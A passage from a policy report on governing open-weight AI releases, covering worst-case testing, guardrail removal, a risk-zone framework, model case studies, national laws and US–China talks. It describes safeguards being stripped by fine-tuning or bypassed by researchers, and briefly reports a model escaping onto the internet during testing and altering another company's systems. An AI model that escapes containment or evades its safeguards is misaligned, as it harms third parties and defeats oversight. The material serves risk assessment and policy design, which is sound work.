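In the last step, the panel decides on release, and it should have more choices than yes and no. It could let the developer sell access while keeping the weights private, or let vetted researchers study the model on the developer's computers. Tse and colleagues also list controlled downloads for approved users as an option. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

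Controlled downloads are much riskier than hosted access. If 200 approved users each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. If a model could help start a pandemic, researchers should use it only on a secure computer that somebody else controls. Somebody also has to arrange and pay for that access beforehand, which nobody did in the bird flu case.

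A passing test result should expire when the model changes. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or how people access it. For example, a pass for GLM-5.2 would have been weak evidence that its successor, GLM-5.3, was safe to release.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran an early worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It had delayed the release in July for more safety testing. Its researchers trained the model to do harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity, under controlled conditions, and compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

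On the biology test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The study concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, but OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it.

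The comparison with DeepSeek and Kimi is more relevant to marginal risk, because anyone could already download those models. It supports OpenAI's decision fairly well. But OpenAI was still accepting a small increase in risk, and a series of small increases produces the 63 per cent. The result also applied only to the models of August 2025, and was no evidence that the next release would be equally harmless.

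Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible on its face but object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have run such tests privately and been satisfied with the results, but outsiders could not tell. The burden of careful testing therefore fell on the company that volunteered for it, which is a good reason to require the test of all developers.

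OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the model's guardrails. Hundreds of versions without them have appeared since the release. Research reviewed by Tse and colleagues also found that removing guardrails increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A developer that tests only the intact version will therefore underestimate the danger by more with each generation. Tse and colleagues now consider worst-case tests of altered models necessary before open release.

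### How long guardrails last

Testing a model roughly as its developer made it isn't enough, because guardrails so far don't survive alteration. A small amount of further training can undo them, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. A law firm that trains a model to draft contracts could make it less safe without noticing, particularly since standard tests often miss the change, as Özcan and colleagues warn.

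A developer can also ship its model with separate software that filters questions and answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. These filters still prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, though they would not slow down the attackers a release agreement is meant to stop.

Researchers have tried two ways to build protection into the weights after the main training. One is to make the model resist alteration, so that removing its guardrails takes nearly as much work as retraining it. The other, "unlearning", is meant to erase dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that very little further training has defeated the leading methods. Both approaches are still worth researching, but some tests have overstated how durable they are. A panel should therefore count a guardrail as protection only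 after an independent team with full access has tried hard to remove it.

The most promising defence is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to recover. Several recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models whose safeguards were added only after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks.

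Filtering has limits too. A user can still give the model a dangerous document, or connect it to a search engine, and ask for help using the information. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities, or how to identify those texts reliably in a training set as large as a frontier model's. Some biologists would lose a useful assistant and might reasonably ask for hosted access to an unfiltered version.

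Removing dangerous documents from the training data probably works less well for cyberattacks than for biology, because the skills overlap with ordinary programming and a model can acquire them by practice. Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Removing documents would not have prevented this, because the ability grew from training that rewarded successful exploits.

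Filtering also affects an agreement's timetable. If a finished model fails the test, filtering its training data would mean retraining it, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The developer would then have a powerful reason to dispute the result. Developers should therefore discuss their filtering plans with the testers before the main training run, when changing them still costs little.

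Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's attack skills, which was a later and probably weaker kind of intervention. Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures at the October launch, because it had not yet published the weights. A panel would most want to know how much further training it would take to restore those skills.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It applies only to open-weight models close to the frontier. It is especially relevant to an agreement because Z.ai is one of the Chinese developers that would have to join, and because under the framework some models should not be released with open weights.

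The framework judges a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment means where and under what conditions people will run the model, including any supervision.
- Threat source means who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to a developer's.
- Enabling capability means what the model can do without its safeguards, including what a skilled adversary could add.
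- Societal resilience means how well a society can prevent, withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable once DNA suppliers start screening their orders.

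That is sensible, but it doesn't specify which countries' resilience counts. An open release reaches every country at once, and a pathogen made in a country with weak defences can spread to better-defended ones. For biological weapons, at least, the panel should pay most attention to the least prepared countries. This gives states without frontier developers another reason to want a part in setting the threshold.

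Tse and colleagues argue for a lower capability threshold for open models because developers give up their other protections when they release a model openly. If a closed model's guardrails and monitoring stop nine out of ten serious attempts at misuse, an open model with the same skills would let through ten times as many. If they stop only half, it would let through twice as many. The difference between the two thresholds should therefore depend on how well closed models are guarded. US government investigators obtained terrorist plans from four leading chatbots, which suggests that the difference may be smaller than closed developers would like. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes closed companies have effective internal controls. Their framework also allows the open threshold to rise over time if outside researchers find and fix enough problems.

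Developers then put the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer may publish the weights with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer restricts or stages the release, perhaps by hosting the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a defined limit in an area such as biology or cyberattack, and the developer suspends or postpones its release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the only remaining option is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

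These are good questions, but the developer answers most of them. The limits come from a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and Tse and colleagues do not quantify how much lower the open threshold should be. They prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each dimension. The developer chooses the zone and the form of release, weighs the benefits against the risk, and decides whether an audit has resolved its doubts. The framework allows for disagreement: "different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model" because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

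Letting developers classify models themselves is a realistic concession to today's companies, but it would defeat an agreement. If nine developers can each choose a zone for the same model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Members could keep the four dimensions and the three zones but have the panel classify each model. They would also need to replace the open-ended comparison of danger and resilience with named tests and a score for each zone. Otherwise, the argument over each model would simply move from the developer to the panel.

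### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its website and programming interface on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Governments can therefore test a model before its open release, and in this case the test took a week.

Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They published nothing about biology, or about what the model could do after someone altered its weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so refusals did not distort the results.

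The findings look reassuring when Kimi K3 is compared with the best closed models, but worrying when it is compared with earlier open ones. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open model, had reached only step 11, and Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. It was still a clear advance on what people could already download, and anyone applying a marginal-risk rule would have had to address that.

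The assessment had little chance of changing the outcome. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* had announced the release date for the weights a week earlier, and said the time until then would be used to align technical details with inference partners and open-source maintainers. The institutes had no authority to delay the release. A bad result on 23 July would have left Moonshot four days to decide whether to break a public promise to its users.

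On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This was a real change for a company that normally publishes quickly. During the delay, selected security partners used the model in controlled settings, which gave them a chance to find flaws in important software before everyone else got the weights.

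The partners had exclusive access to the model only briefly, if at all. Paying subscribers could use it by 15 August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), and the cheapest plan cost $18 a month. Tse and colleagues describe access for vetted partners first, then broader access, then release of the weights, but their source for this is a statement by Z.ai, which also co-wrote the framework. It is clear only that Z.ai staged the release of the weights.

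According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai used the time to add systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and to train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the released weights, and it did not stop Fasano and colleagues from getting past the model's safeguards in most of their tests. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

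The weights appeared on 28 August. The German technology site KIberblick concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and doubted that the release helped attackers much. The most compressed version is still 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have bought access for $20. That holds for attackers who don't mind the provider watching them, but a terrorist has more reason to pay for privacy. A desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a less compressed version.

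GLM-5.3's licence requires any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model as a service. This covers the large cloud companies, which already have security departments and reputations to protect, but exempts the small hosts that an attacker would be more likely to choose.

The dates of the government assessments show how little the developers' timetables had to do with the testers'.

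| Model | Weights published | Government assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July (CAISI) | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 23 July (AISI and CAISI) | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 17 September (CAISI) | 20 days after |

CAISI (2026) took about three weeks to finish a full assessment of GLM-5.2, even though it had the public weights from the day of release. The quick test of Kimi K3 was narrower. The 11 days that Moonshot allowed and the 14 that Z.ai allowed would both have been too short for a full assessment, let alone for worst-case training and an outside audit. By the time CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, people had been downloading it for nearly three weeks.

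Two governments examined Kimi K3 through a hosted service but had no power over its release. Z.ai chose to delay the release of GLM-5.3, but it also chose the partners, the length of the delay and the standard for ending it. An agreement would need developers who are willing to wait, as Z.ai was, testers whom the developers do not choose, and a panel that can extend the delay. Whether any government could already have imposed this on either company depends on national law.

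Six weeks would be a reasonable minimum testing period for a model near the threshold. It allows three weeks for assessment and three for worst-case testing and the audit, and is still much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. Biology may need longer, since the 2025 laboratory trial ran from June to August. The panel should therefore require a new trial only when quicker tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold. The six weeks should begin when the testers receive full access. Otherwise, a developer could announce its model early but hand over the weights late, leaving the testers only a few days.

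## Checking what national law already requires

An international agreement on open release only needs to cover what national laws don't. To find the gaps, it helps to compare whether each jurisdiction requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights, whether they must tell anyone, whether the government can stop the release, and whether the rules apply to foreign models. As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest rules in force. The United States relies mainly on voluntary measures, and China is drafting export controls that might require a licence for some open releases. None of the three requires a model to pass an independent test for biological danger before a developer publishes its weights.

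### The American review of new models

The main federal measure is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order does not authorise agencies to require a licence to publish a model.

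The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the review would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Yet a release agreement would be most useful in biology.

The government's review also excludes open-weight models from testing for now, according to two people who heard advisers say so at a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Officials might still review such models later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American news reports.

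The White House framework for testing AI models exempts American open-weight models, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The exemption also seems to cover Chinese ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Outsiders can't check the wording because the White House showed the framework only to the companies. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September. It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

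MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and the exemption would free that version from review. A developer could therefore avoid federal testing by publishing a model's weights, which it can't take back afterward.

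The exemption fits the administration's earlier policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models to speed up innovation, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

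### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

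The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

On 3 December the White House said the six had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

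The accord would do little about a dangerous open release, because none of the four layers lets anyone outside the company delay publication. Amazon, whose Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

### State laws

California has gone further than the federal government. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident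 to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

These duties apply to both open and closed models. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is about the same as the Belfer Center group's threshold for a major attack.

SB 53 requires disclosure but gives the state no power to approve or refuse a release. A company writes its own framework, chooses its own tests and may publish its assessment on the same day as the weights. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's heaviest duties. Most of the law does not apply to a start-up with little revenue, even if its model is very capable, and none of it applies to a developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below the law's computing threshold.

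New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, but Congress could override some state rules. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

### Fable and Mythos

The most forceful American action against an AI model in 2026 concerned two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

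Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their findings. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated access by a foreign national as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

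Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Access to Mythos 5 resumed for some American organizations, and Anthropic kept negotiating with the government about its other partners.

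The original finding may not have justified such a strong response. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which normally publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CAISI's researchers judged Fable 5's safeguards to be extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them.

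Under the order, a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

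### Why the same power fails on published weights

Commerce could withdraw Fable 5 by writing to Anthropic alone because Anthropic controlled every copy that customers used. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. Anthropic could then have shut down its own service, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the model.

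Users could also turn to other developers. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised businesses a model they could download and run on their own hardware, according to the legal site Lawfare. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Even for hosted models, the legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but its controls covered all foreign nationals. It had also said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week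 later.

Export law applies more readily to unpublished weights than to published ones. Giving a foreigner a copy of the weights probably transfers technology, whereas a user of a hosted model sees only its answers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But American export rules generally exempt material already available to the public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but it excluded published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

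This exemption makes sense for textbooks and ordinary software, since nobody can stop foreigners from reading what everyone else can read. But it also lets the developer of a dangerous model escape the controls by releasing the model openly, which is what the controls should prevent.

Commerce might be able to write to an American developer before publication, as it did to Anthropic after the release of Fable 5. This use of its power would be untested, and the developer could challenge it on free speech grounds. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Officials would also need to learn of the danger in time, which is harder when open-weight models are exempt from the review meant to warn them.

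Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from these models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint has to be something that people can't easily get elsewhere. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, which meet this condition better than published weights do. Chip controls can delay a foreign developer, but they affect dangerous and harmless models alike, and they become less effective as training needs less computation.

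MacCarthy would also use domestic law against repositories and cloud companies. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run large models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could apply to all four companies. Critics reply that only law-abiding users would comply. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and says that forcing dangerous models underground would still deter ordinary users.

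That is probably true of casual misuse, but a determined terrorist could still find a copy elsewhere. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts and developers, and therefore recommends cooperating with China.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the most complete on all four questions. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add models trained with less computation if they have similar capabilities or impact. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model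 from theft.

Open-source developers don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that the Act requires of others. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a frontier model doesn't release a developer from the testing duties. The exemption also requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The licence for GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because of the security review it requires of large companies.

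The Act covers foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, including by direct download. Moonshot and Z.ai should therefore have the same duties as Mistral when their models meet the threshold. But a strong open-weight model trained with little computation could stay below the threshold unless the Commission acts.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the Act. For open-weight models, the code focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users, according to Özcan and colleagues. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, but Meta declined to sign it. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply.

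Someone who removes a published model's guardrails will usually not have these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing guardrails takes a tiny fraction of that.

The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce them started on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million,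 far less than a leading model can cost to train.

However, the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so an order to withdraw an open-weight model could come too late to stop people from copying it.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The measures regulate services for the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment. A developer that only publishes weights for foreigners to download probably isn't providing such a service.

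China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, pays more attention to weapons. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers the risk that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so it can influence what companies test for but doesn't give officials the power to block a release.

Export controls could give officials that power. In July Lawfare mentioned reports that Beijing was considering them for new open-weight models, and on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing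 for open-source exports.

The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the model itself, not the kind of remote access that Commerce restricted in June. Controlling transfer is the better way to prevent irreversible releases. Weights that a developer has not yet published can't qualify as already public, so the first open release of a restricted model might need a licence. Beijing could then refuse the licence before anyone downloaded the model.

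Much depends on how officials use that opportunity, since a simplified licence might involve a serious safety check or only a form. The ministry has named preventing misuse as one aim, but an export licence can also protect Chinese companies from foreign competitors. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Nineteen days after the ministry announced the draft, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the proposal has not stopped open releases of leading models.

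The United Kingdom has much expertise on the subject but little law. AISI can test models when developers cooperate, or after they publish the weights, but it has no power to delay a release. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no British framework aimed at open-weight models. They expected an AI bill that year, but the government did not introduce one.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules for publishing the weights of a new frontier model in December 2026.

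| Jurisdiction | Must the developer test it? | Must it tell anyone? | Can the government stop publication? | Do the rules reach foreign models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No. The review is voluntary and reportedly exempts open models | No general duty | Perhaps, through an untested use of export law | Not before release, though CAISI tests some |
| California | Large developers must assess risks but choose the tests | Yes, the public, and the state after an incident | No | In principle, but enforcement abroad is hard |
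| European Union | Yes, if it has systemic risk | Yes, the Commission | It can order withdrawal, but publication needs no prior approval | Yes, if they are on the EU market |
| China | For some public services in China | Yes, for exports of listed technologies | Possibly, under the draft export controls | Mainly as services in China |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No specific power | AISI tests some, without a power to block them |

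National governments could fill several of these gaps without a treaty. The United States could include open-weight models in its review and test for biological as well as cyber danger. The EU could require a waiting period before publication, and China could make a safety test part of its export licence.

National laws can't stop a dangerous model from being released in another country. If the EU refused to allow a model and its developer published it elsewhere, Europeans would face almost the same risk as if the EU had approved it. Even the United States and China, the two governments with the most influence, need each other's cooperation. In the earlier example, restraint by American developers alone gained no time, but restraint by every Chinese and American developer gained seven months. An agreement could make each government's restrictions conditional on the other's.

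The governments also need a common definition of danger. California uses a training threshold of 10^26 operations, the EU starts from 10^25, and the American review uses a classified cyber threshold that a Chinese regulator can't apply. The same model could face strict duties in the EU and none under US federal law. It could also meet every legal requirement without an independent laboratory testing whether it helps people make a pathogen.

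These laws also give states without frontier developers no say in a release and no right to see the test results. The European Commission must consider risks to Europe, and American officials decide what threatens American security.

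## Choosing an international forum and form of agreement

An agreement on open release has to include the United States and China, bind companies, and involve people who can assess model tests. It also has to start soon, because open models trail closed ones by only months. No existing forum meets all these conditions. The table compares the main candidates, with rough estimates of speed based on how each has worked so far.

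| Forum | Members | What it can require | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both accept | Weeks or months | Depends on whom they send |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | New laws in every UN member state | Months, without a veto | Little on AI |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | Treaty duties, but changes need consensus | Years | Biology |
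| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU, without China or Russia | Nothing by law, but members align their export controls | About a year | Biology, chemistry and export control |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | Yearly meetings | 40 independent experts |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Nothing by law | Months | Members' own agencies |
| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten governments, without China | Nothing | Weeks or months for a joint test | Model testing |
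| Frontier Model Forum | Leading American developers | What members accept | Weeks or months | Companies' own researchers |

The bodies that can create legal duties know little about AI. Government testers and companies know the most about it, but they have no legal authority and work in groups that do not include China. A small forum is more likely to reach agreement. If each government had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a text, all would accept it 64 per cent of the time in a group of two, 21 per cent of the time in a group of seven, and about once in 7,500 attempts in a group of 40. Negotiators revise a text until governments can accept it, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it is still a reason to start with the two governments that matter most.

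### The US–China talks in 2026

The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. They trace the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly.

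After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. Of everything either government has announced, this is closest to the purpose of a release agreement, since open release is the easiest way for a terrorist group to get a capable model. But Bessent described a plan and gave no rules. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a much vaguer promise.

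The first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks already had senior officials and a regular timetable, which probably helped the dialogue start. But they are a poor setting for discussing pathogens, and they put AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, so either side may be tempted to trade one for another.

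Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, whose passages on AI are almost identical. Both passages describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions nonstate actors, weapons or published weights. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though some analysts thought regular working-level contact was valuable in itself.

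*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the likely agenda for the November AI dialogue between China and the United States, based on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed shared categories of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI, but not open release. Shared risk categories would still help with a release agreement, because two governments that define "major risk" differently can't apply the same threshold.

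On 10 November Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to share best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A shared method would be useful, but Bessent did not say that either country would have to test a model or act on a bad result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle applies to armies and would not affect a terrorist with a downloaded model. The two leaders still disagreed about regulation, with Trump warning that it could hamper innovation and Xi wanting AI to remain under human control, according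 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal, but the report is weak evidence because Bessent described no such deal.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that it was still due that month. By early December, neither government was known to have announced an outcome. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

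### What the two governments have committed to

Neither government is known to have signed anything about AI during these talks. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum, but it was about crisis communications between their armed forces.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status | Does it cover open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Protocol on nonstate actors | A plan Bessent announced, with no published text | Not explicitly |
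| September | Further dialogue and an incident channel | Matching statements by both governments | No |
| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's expectation | Only indirectly |
| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | An understanding Bessent described | No |

The September agreement is the firmest of these because both governments described it in nearly the same words. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Abiri makes the more important point that reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system.

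### Should the talks aim for limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain an exchange of technical information. Each government would explain how it tests models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and how it reduces those dangers. Each would then decide for itself what to do, without making its safety measures conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country thought this wise for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

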